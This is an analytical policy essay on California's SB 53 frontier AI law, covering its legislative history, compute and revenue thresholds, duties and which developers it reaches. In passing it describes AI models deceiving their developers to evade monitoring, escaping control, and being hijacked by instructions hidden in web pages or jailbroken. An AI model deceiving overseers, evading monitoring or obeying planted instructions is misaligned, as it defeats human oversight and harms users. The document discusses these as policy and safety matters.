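At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to add a second condition. To count as large, a developer also needed more than $100 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) dates the amended text to 17 July.

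The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two reasons for the revenue test. It quoted the report's advice that compute may work best as an initial filter, and presented the test as a response to that advice. It also wanted to spare smaller startups an undue burden. The revenue figure came from Anthropic, which had mentioned it a week earlier in a proposal for transparency rules.

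Only the second reason explains the amendment. A developer now had to meet both the compute and revenue conditions, so the revenue test could exempt developers from the law but could not add any that the compute threshold had missed. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a company can afford, because a young laboratory with rich investors can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it has sold anything.

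The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had wanted the bill to focus on the risk of the model rather than the size of the developer, arguing that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. They had also warned against falling back on a second threshold based on spending. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that had been in the March version but was no longer in the bill.

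### The September compromise

Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September, and the changes were large enough to send it back to the committee. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for this second hearing, lists three changes to the bill's coverage:

- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Foundation models below the compute threshold no longer counted, even if their developer had trained a larger one.
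- Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold received a lighter set of duties.

According to the analysis, Wiener narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments removed yearly independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the Attorney General's power to revise the definition of a covered developer. The committee separately justified the two levels of duty by saying that the better-resourced companies could bear stricter rules, while every developer above the compute threshold would still have to meet a minimum. It did not explain why the dividing line should be $500 million.

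At a hearing on 11 September, Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so his administration was in a strong bargaining position.

Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked about malicious developers with less than $500 million, who would be "under the radar". Wiener replied that he did not want to place the same obligations on startups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that few laboratories could afford to train a model at this scale. He conceded that someone could always ignore the law. His answer explains why startups should have less paperwork, but doesn't show that their models would be less dangerous.

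The table shows the duties three hypothetical developers would have under each version of the bill. Each has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and they differ only in revenue. "Full" means the heaviest duties in that version, which became lighter in September.

| Version | $50 million | $200 million | $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Full | Full | Full |
| 17 July | None | Full | Full |
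| 5 September, later enacted | Basic | Basic | Full |

The September version therefore reduced the duties of the middle company but restored some for the smallest, which the July amendments had exempted. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations overlooked these restored duties when they complained that the amended bill covered models above 10^26 operations "but only if" their developers had at least $500 million in revenue.

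The committee approved the bill 12 to 1, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### The enacted definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) builds its trigger from four definitions, each resting on the one before:

1. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It must meet all three conditions.
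2. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
3. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to, and has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass that threshold.
4. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

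The first definition, like the EU's, probably leaves out a model that only predicts protein structures. The second includes integer operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by using whole-number arithmetic.

The third definition includes planned compute. A company that starts a training run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day. If it plans to stop at 9 × 10^25 but later decides to continue to 1.1 × 10^26, it becomes one when its plans change. The law has no rule for a company that starts a large run and abandons it halfway. It is also unclear whether an unfinished model is a frontier model before its total passes 10^26, because the definition of a frontier model includes only compute already used.

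Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. The July amendments counted only the developer's own revenue, but the enacted text also counts its affiliates' revenue. A laboratory with no sales can therefore be a large frontier developer if its parent company has enough revenue, and a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

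### What counts towards 10^26

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning:

9 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26

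Neither stage passes the threshold alone, but together they do. The total does not include inference compute.

The words "the developer applies", which were not in the July amendments, make it clearer that a developer need not count the compute its customers use to fine-tune the model. The definitions are harder to apply to a company that builds on another developer's model. If a second company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own, the finished model has used 1.1 × 10^26 and appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the second company has used only 2 × 10^25. The more natural reading is that neither company is a frontier developer, although the text is ambiguous.

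SB 53 does not mention distillation, teacher models or synthetic data. It requires developers to count the stages it names but does not specify whether that list is complete. In the earlier distillation example, the student passes 10^26 only if the count includes the teacher's original training. The wording gives little support for including that training, because a student is normally a new model rather than a modification of its teacher.

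A company that trained both models is already a frontier developer because of the teacher, but the answer would determine whether the student needs its own transparency report. For a company whose student learned from someone else's model, the answer could decide whether SB 53 applies at all.

The law also has no margin of error and no rule for discarded training runs. The European Commission gives guidance on the first, and the Frontier Model Forum gives guidance on the second. A developer close to the threshold has to make its own choices and be ready to defend them.

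### One developer at two levels of revenue

The company that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is about to release its model to the public is a frontier developer whether it and its affiliates had $200 million or $600 million in revenue last year. It is a large frontier developer only if they had $600 million.

| Duty | $200 million | $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report by the time of release | Yes | Yes |
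| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the company's framework | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with reasons | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
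| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |

The basic transparency report requires only the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A company could publish all of this without revealing whether it had tested the model for anything dangerous.

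A large developer's frontier AI framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company chooses its own capability thresholds, which affect what it must do under its framework but not whether SB 53 covers it.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Critical safety incidents include harm from such a risk, and death or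 injury caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Neither company may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. Neither may retaliate against employees responsible for addressing safety risks who report a serious danger to the authorities, and both must tell those employees about their rights. The larger company must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These protections also cover reports of dangers from a frontier developer's smaller foundation models, as Wiener pointed out at the hearing. The bill does not protect employees of a company that has never started training a frontier model.

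The two companies differ most in the penalties they face for violating SB 53. The larger one faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the smaller company faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it publishes nothing or fails to report an incident. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue either company.

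If the smaller company grows, its duties change at the start of the year after its revenue passes the threshold. Suppose its revenue is $200 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. It remains at the basic level throughout 2027 and becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, even if it has not trained another model.

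## How far does SB 53's trigger follow the report?

California officials presented SB 53 as a product of the working group's report. In a September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated its July statement that the bill "seeks to implement" the report's recommendations, but later in the analysis it wrote only that the bill incorporates "some" of them. When Newsom signed the bill, the Governor's Office called it "responsive to the recommendations in the report".

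The Legislature also cites the working group in the law's opening findings. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, the group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". Other findings closely repeat five of the report's eight key principles, including those on balancing benefits against risks, transparency and incident reporting. None repeats the eighth principle, on thresholds.

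The report's influence on SB 53 is therefore clearer in the duties the law imposes than in its choice of which developers to cover. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which explains how the bill was narrowed, likewise says the report emphasised whistleblower protections and alignment with leading safety practices. The table compares the law's trigger with the report's advice on thresholds.

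| The report's advice | SB 53 | How closely it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a measure that matches the law's aim | Compute picks out the frontier, and revenue picks out companies that can afford heavier duties | Closely |
| Do not use compute alone | Basic duties depend on compute alone; heavier duties also depend on revenue | Partly |
| If using compute at all, use it as an initial filter | Duties begin at 10^26 operations, and no later examination changes who has them | Disputed |
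| Avoid generic measures of company size, though small-business exemptions can help startups | Low revenue reduces a frontier developer's duties; high revenue alone does not bring a company under the law | Fairly closely |
| Develop risk evaluations into a usable threshold | Large developers must set their own capability thresholds, but the results do not affect coverage | In the duties only |
| Develop measures of downstream impact | No such measure | Not at all |
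| Make it possible to change both the values and the measures | A state department recommends changes each year, but only the Legislature can make them | Partly |

In both of its analyses, the committee quoted the report's advice on scope, in which Bommasani and colleagues call a single metric inadequate and point to the EU AI Act as a more flexible model. The committee added that the bill "draws inspiration" from both the report and the Act. But the Act lets the European Commission add a model below the compute threshold to the regulated class, and SB 53 gives no California official a similar power.

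### Is compute a filter in SB 53?

Whether a model passes 10^26 operations largely determines how its developer is treated under SB 53. The law does not require any official to examine whether the model is dangerous, and a developer cannot escape its duties by showing that the model is harmless. If the threshold were only a filter, the developer's treatment would remain undecided until someone had examined the model.

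A company that has never started training a frontier model has no duties under the law's transparency and reporting rules, whatever its models can do. The law encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models but does not require it.

Three invented companies show how this differs from a two-stage rule that starts with compute and then evaluates the risk.

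| Company | SB 53 | Compute first, evaluation second |
|---|---|---|
| A: 2 × 10^26 operations, $3 billion in revenue, harmless model | Full duties | Examined, then released from heavier duties |
| B: 2 × 10^26 operations, $50 million in revenue, dangerous model | Basic duties | Examined, then given heavier duties |
| C: 5 × 10^25 operations, $3 billion in revenue, dangerous model | No duties | Missed |

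Both rules miss company C because they start with compute. They give opposite results for A and B because SB 53's second test is revenue, while the two-stage rule's is an evaluation of risk.

There is a good argument that SB 53 follows the report anyway. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a filter to find developers that "may warrant greater scrutiny", but they did not say that a regulator had to do the scrutinising. Their eighth principle lists disclosure requirements and adverse event reporting among the interventions that a threshold might trigger, and SB 53's thresholds trigger both. Large frontier developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, which gives outsiders a closer look at the companies the filter selects.

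If these duties are the closer scrutiny, company A has little reason to complain, because much of the work the law requires would show that its model is harmless. The duties are also light enough for a crude measure to trigger them. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for requiring disclosure and incident reporting instead of approval before release, arguing that this leaves companies room to experiment and gives policymakers the information to write better rules later.

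The argument is much weaker for company B. Its transparency report does not have to discuss risk, and it has to report most kinds of critical safety incident only after someone has been hurt or property damaged. SB 53 covers company B because of the compute it used, but nobody has to look more closely at whether its model is dangerous. SB 53 therefore resembles the report's filter for large frontier developers but not for smaller ones, whose basic duties depend on compute alone.

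The threshold also seems high for a filter, since lighter duties allow a lower one. SB 53 imposes much lighter duties than SB 1047 would have, yet it keeps the same threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure.

The Legislature's stated purpose explains this better than the report does. In its findings, the Legislature declares a need to track the frontier and warn the public of risks from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems". A high threshold suits that aim, but it mainly identifies the companies at the front of the field. A screen for risk would also be designed to include dangerous models that are less advanced.

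### Two readings of the revenue test

Both sides of the debate over SB 53 could cite the report in support of their view of the revenue test. In the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted the report's caution against "generic developer-level thresholds", including its example of DeepSeek. They argued that the bill focused on large developers and so failed to address the risks of powerful models from small ones.

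They did not quote the report's advice on how to help startups. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that if a law aims to encourage young companies, exempting small businesses "may be appropriate", with revenue as one way to define the exemption. The report cautions most strongly against using size to find dangerous models, but it accepts using size to limit the burden of regulation.

SB 53 uses revenue for the second purpose. Its revenue test cannot bring in a large business that is only experimenting with AI, so it avoids one of the problems the report raises with size thresholds.

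DeepSeek is also a poor example of what the revenue test misses. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the company's latest models at the time were below the compute threshold. Removing the revenue test would not have brought those models under the law. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies had a real concern about small developers, but the DeepSeek example was evidence against the compute threshold.

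Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill rightly exempted smaller companies that were "less likely to develop powerful models". That is a sensible reason not to regulate every AI startup, but the compute threshold already excludes startups that train smaller models. The revenue test matters only for developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a low likelihood of developing powerful models is no longer a good reason to exempt them.

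The law's findings partly support the startup reading. The Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Company B is small, but it isn't behind the frontier if 10^26 operations marks the frontier. The revenue test therefore protects more companies than the finding describes. The finding may fit better as training at this scale becomes common, because a small company could then pass the threshold with a model well behind the best ones. The revenue test would spare that company the heavier duties even if the Legislature didn't change the compute threshold.

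Bommasani and colleagues mention an existing American revenue threshold of $500,000, while SB 53 sets its threshold a thousand times higher, at $500 million. A developer with $400 million in yearly sales is small compared with Google, but most people would not call it a small business, and it could probably afford to write a safety framework. The original July figure of $100 million was easier to defend as protection for startups.

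On balance, the report's acceptance of small-business exemptions fits SB 53's purpose better than its caution about company size does. That caution still applies to the result, because a low-revenue developer with a dangerous frontier model has lighter duties than a high-revenue developer with a harmless one.

### Capability thresholds became a duty

The report called thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but unfinished. SB 53 uses such thresholds in the framework that a large frontier developer must publish, not in its trigger. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows several tiers of thresholds, but it does not specify which capabilities to test or what score is too high.

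This duty came from the amendments of July 2025. Until then, the bill had concentrated on how companies tested their models and reduced the risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that this might not reveal enough about what the models could do, and it took two examples from the working group's report:

- Google had stated that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an "early warning" threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google thought that a revised version might reach the critical level within months.
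- OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross its threshold for high risk.

In both cases, readers could use the company's threshold to interpret the test results. The committee argued that publishing the thresholds would also let outside experts test the models against them and check the company's conclusions.

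The July amendments went further and would have required a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Attorney General the first time a model reached one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capability or catastrophic risk. An evaluation result would then have triggered a legal duty before any harm occurred. The enacted law has no such rule. Its four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm or a model that deceives its developer.

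Suppose a large developer decides that a score of 80 percent on a test of biological knowledge requires stronger safeguards, and its new model scores 85 percent. If the developer promised in its framework to apply those safeguards before release, it must do so, because SB 53 requires it to follow its own framework. If it had set the threshold at 90 percent, the same model would not have required them. A rival could choose a different test.

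The state therefore enforces promises that the companies write themselves. This keeps the statute from relying on a test score that may soon become useless. It also matches a suggestion in the report that companies' safety frameworks could lead to agreement on which risks to measure. Once several frameworks are public, regulators can compare them and see where companies agree.

But Bommasani and colleagues hoped third-party auditing would help to harmonise the thresholds, and the September amendments removed the bill's audits. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the remaining enforcement as more "trust" than "verify", because it depended on whistleblowers and incident reports. A company may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions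 as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Some redactions will be sensible, since a detailed test of biological weapons knowledge could help someone trying to make such weapons. But redactions will also make it harder for outside experts to repeat the evaluations, and the committee had counted their ability to do so as a further benefit of publishing the thresholds.

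Putting capability thresholds in the duties instead of the trigger was a reasonable response to doubts about which evaluations to trust, but it leaves a serious gap in the trigger. Only companies that already exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds have to set capability thresholds, so the evaluations cannot identify a dangerous model below the compute threshold or a small developer that deserves heavier duties.

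### No test of downstream impact

SB 53 has no threshold for the number of people or businesses that use a model, or for the kinds of decisions it influences. The law does not cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if thousands of employers use it to choose whom to hire.

The law's aim explains much of this. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks from a single incident, such as a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people. Biased hiring decisions spread over many employers do not fit that definition. Bommasani and colleagues recommend matching the measure to the law's aim, with impact thresholds for laws that aim to limit large-scale disruption or harm from adoption. Their rule therefore does not require an impact threshold in SB 53.

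The choice leaves part of Newsom's criticism of SB 1047 unanswered, because SB 53's trigger also doesn't depend on where or how people use a model. SB 53 imposes lighter duties than SB 1047 would have, so it regulates harmless uses less, but it doesn't regulate high-stakes uses of smaller models at all.

The law also does little to prepare for a later threshold based on impact. The report names downstream impact as an area where the public lacks information and transparency rules could help. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but not how many people use it or for what. Incident reports will provide some evidence of severe harm, but they will not show how widely organisations depend on a model that has not yet caused any.

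### Smaller developers and models behind the frontier

The Legislature acknowledged that its trigger might become too narrow. It wrote in the findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that California may then need more legislation.

Bommasani and colleagues described the problem as a current one, writing that many small organisations "can develop" hugely influential and potentially risky models and giving DeepSeek as an example. The two statements are compatible if an influential or risky model is not yet a catastrophic one. The most severe dangers could plausibly appear first in the most advanced models and reach smaller developers later. In that case, a law that starts with frontier models can give the state some warning.

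How much warning depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. Reason Foundation warns that a fixed threshold will miss new models that are as powerful as today's but need less training, while it still covers older, inefficient ones. It states that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take, two years later:

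10^26 × 2^(−24/16) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25

This improvement is slower than any of the estimates compared earlier, but an equally capable model would still need only about a third of the compute in SB 53's threshold. The future described in the Legislature's finding could therefore arrive within two years of the first dangerous frontier model.

The July version of the bill required the Attorney General to promptly send the Legislature a proposal for managing the risk if he determined that less well-resourced developers, or developers far behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. He could not add those developers to the law himself. The enacted version keeps the legislative finding about this risk but drops the Attorney General's duty. The Department of Technology now reviews the definitions each year, with instructions to keep them focused on the frontier and on well-resourced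 developers. It could still warn the Legislature about smaller developers, but its instructions don't specifically require it to look for them.

Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out the same gap soon after the law passed. Singer was one of the report's two lead writers, but here he and Phillips-Robins wrote for themselves, not the working group. They described the thresholds as a way to cover the largest developers and the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks without burdening smaller companies. They also noted that most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds.

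They did not present the compute threshold as a reliable guide to risk. They noted that in tests by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking and to jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The tests measured the models' safeguards and do not establish that DeepSeek's models could cause a catastrophe. But they show why compute is a poor substitute for an evaluation. Two models with similar abilities can differ greatly in how easily someone can misuse them, and counting training operations will not reveal the difference.

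### Could companies avoid the thresholds?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a different criticism, that the trigger creates a "regulatory cliff". A company might keep a model just below 10^26 operations, or organise its business to keep revenue below $500 million. Brookings defends the thresholds as an attempt to regulate systems that pose risks to society as a whole while sparing the rest of the industry.

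The incentive to avoid the thresholds is probably weak for now. A small developer that passes 10^26 operations has only the basic duties, and SB 53 sets no civil penalty for neglecting them, so it would have little reason to train a worse model to avoid them. Larger companies have more substantial duties, but Anthropic told legislators that the duties would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

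Avoiding the revenue threshold would be even less attractive. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a company could stay under the threshold only by turning away sales. The lost income would almost certainly exceed the cost of writing a framework.

These calculations depend on the duties staying light. In November 2026, the Governor of California proposed independent testing. If the state used the same two thresholds for that testing, companies would gain more by staying below them. The state would then have a stronger reason to check developers' compute figures, and to give a small developer whose model fails a safety test the same duties as a large one.

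## Which models and developers does the 10^26 line catch?

Public estimates put two models above 10^26 operations in mid-2025, and forecasters expected about 30 by the start of 2027. Nobody outside the companies has a complete list, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish their compute totals. Training one such model makes a company a frontier developer, so which companies have trained one matters more than how many models there are.

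### The estimates so far

The first model above the threshold was probably xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed were above 10^25. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26. Another eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no estimate, so some of them may also have exceeded 10^26.

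In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major laboratories to pass it soon.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Probably, but the estimate is speculative |
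| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Too close to tell |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | Probably not, though training was unfinished |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

In September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run. It also estimated that training compute was growing about fivefold a year, which would have produced a run of roughly 3 × 10^27 operations by that date. Either the leading companies departed from the trend or they stopped publishing enough for outsiders to measure their largest runs, and both explanations are plausible. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that OpenAI broke the pattern of its earlier releases with GPT-5, which would otherwise have needed 10^27 operations for its main training run.

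The figure of 30 models by the start of 2027 is the median of a projection Epoch AI made in May 2025. Its cautious scenario gives about 10 and its aggressive one about 80. The projection includes only notable, publicly known models and counts all versions built on one main training run as a single model. SB 53 also covers unreleased models, and a developer may have to publish a separate transparency report for each new version. The law could therefore cover more models than projected even if the forecast is right.

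Brookings states that no current foundation model meets the 10^26 threshold and that it is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. That is hard to reconcile with the estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4. Brookings also says the law covers about five to eight companies, but the law covers only companies that have trained or started training a frontier model. If no model came close to 10^26, it would probably cover none.

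### How outsiders estimate an unpublished figure

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, researchers can estimate its training compute with the formula given earlier. Otherwise, they look for evidence of how many chips the developer used and for how long. Epoch AI estimated the compute for xAI's Grok-2 from its training time, the available hardware and public statements by the company and Elon Musk. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch had little more than comments suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which it derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations.

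If even this evidence is missing, researchers can estimate a model's compute from its test scores. Epoch AI uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve for each benchmark, showing how scores rise with compute. It then uses each curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the model's score, and takes the median of these estimates. Because methods improve, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

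Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known compute of one model at a time and estimating it from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. An error of the average size in either direction would put GPT-4.5 between 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26, a range that includes California's threshold. The method also doesn't work for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on inference compute, and nearly all leading models are now reasoning models.

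The labels in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* indicate how far off an estimate may be. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 30. Taken literally, a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 means the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI argued for a narrower range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 by comparing it with Anthropic's other models, but that range also includes the threshold.

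Combining estimates may not settle whether a model reached the threshold, as GPT-5 shows. One comparison puts its training compute at roughly a fifth of Grok 4's, or about 10^26, which suggests that it was at the threshold. Another puts it below GPT-4.5's, which would be less than 6.4 × 10^25, clearly below the threshold, if the mid-2025 estimate for GPT-4.5 was right.

A newer source of evidence is the number of chips each company uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers, which Epoch AI lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the former xAI. The largest known AI data centre, used by Anthropic, has the power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If the whole site trained one model at 40 percent of that speed, it would reach 10^26 operations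 in about four days:

10^26 ÷ (7 × 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3.6 × 10^5 seconds

The largest developers have enough chips to exceed the threshold easily. That makes it hard to believe that a company of this size has never started a run that large, though it isn't proof, since these developers also use their chips for experiments and for answering customers.

### DeepSeek's position

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for anyone to calculate its compute. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion on each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025):

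6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives the same total, which is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the European one. Adding the reasoning training behind R1-Zero, which used about a fifth as much compute, would raise the total to only about 4 × 10^24. Even mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, still below 10^26. This result is much more certain than any of the estimates for closed models near the threshold.

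It also means California could not have caught DeepSeek-V3 by copying the European figure. To include that model, a compute threshold would have to be below 3.3 × 10^24, where it would also include many weaker models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation found DeepSeek's models vulnerable to jailbreaking and hijacking. Hijacking probably matters more to ordinary users. It happens when a model working on someone's behalf follows instructions hidden in a web page or document it reads. Better resistance to jailbreaking would offer less protection in an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and retrain it to stop refusing.

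If SB 53 had covered DeepSeek, it would not have required the company to fix either weakness, but the risk assessment summaries that large frontier developers must publish might have revealed the problem.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed models in cyberattack and defence skills. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

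This lag doesn't show whether open-weight models exceed 10^26 operations. Suppose a closed model used 5 × 10^26 operations, as Grok 4 did, and an open-weight model matches it six months later. At Tadepalli's efficiency rate, with requirements halving every nine months, the second model would need:

5 × 10^26 × 2^(−6/9) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

It would still be above the threshold. To get below 10^26, its developer would have to cut the compute fivefold in six months, a rate of 25-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, but 25-fold is within its range of uncertainty, and distillation could help. So a small gap in ability doesn't show which side of the threshold a model is on.

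The number of parameters doesn't determine whether a model passes the threshold either. The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) describes a model from the French company Mistral that is larger than DeepSeek-V3. If such a model used all its parameters on every token, it would pass 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens, not much more than DeepSeek used. If it used 50 billion parameters per token, it would need about 330 trillion tokens. This gap is larger than any plausible difference in the amount of training text, so a trillion-parameter model could be well above the threshold or far below it.

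For a legislature worried about cyberattacks, the lag between closed and open-weight models may matter more than the compute total. A dangerous skill that first appears in a closed model may appear about half a year later in a model anyone can download. If SB 53 covers the closed model's developer, that developer's risk assessments could give the state some warning. But the law does nothing to delay the open-weight model unless its developer is covered and has promised safeguards.

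### Missed by compute or excused by revenue

Meta is the clearest example of a large company that the compute threshold may have missed, at least for a time. In mid-2025, its largest models were estimated to have taken 3.8 × 10^25 and 5.2 × 10^25 operations to train, while its revenue was far above $500 million. If those were its largest training runs, Meta had no duties under the transparency rules. A compute threshold of 10^25 would have changed that, but a lower revenue threshold would not have.

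Amazon is in the same position with its open-weight model, Ergo. Its revenue is clearly above the threshold, so it bears the full duties if Ergo or any other model it has trained exceeds 10^26, and no duties otherwise. Mistral and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, would each have to pass both the compute and revenue thresholds to bear the full duties.

The revenue test excludes companies that have passed 10^26 but, together with their affiliates, had no more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company would need enough money for a very expensive training run despite having few sales. The public estimates contain no clear example. xAI might once have been a candidate, but it is now part of SpaceX, whose revenue counts under the affiliate rule. The debate in Sacramento about small developers of dangerous frontier models therefore concerned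 a group that may still have no members, though it could gain some as training becomes cheaper.

The threshold also continues to cover models after they fall behind the frontier, so Grok-3 will legally remain a frontier model however far later models surpass it. Reason Foundation had this problem in mind when it warned that a fixed threshold would keep flagging inefficient models. This has little practical effect while the old model's developer is also training newer, larger ones.

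### Who has acted as a covered developer

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 without creating a public register of covered developers. Companies decide for themselves whether they are above the thresholds. *California's SB 53: Understanding the Obligations in Effect Now and Into 2027*, a guide for businesses from July 2026, tells them to carry out a "threshold analysis". In November, *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and co-authors, still listed which companies such rules should cover as one of the design choices California faced in implementing the law.

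OpenAI has accepted that the law applies to it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, in an early public allegation under the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that this rating required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

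OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had only substitute tests for such independence, none of them definitive. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and did not argue that the law failed to cover it. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

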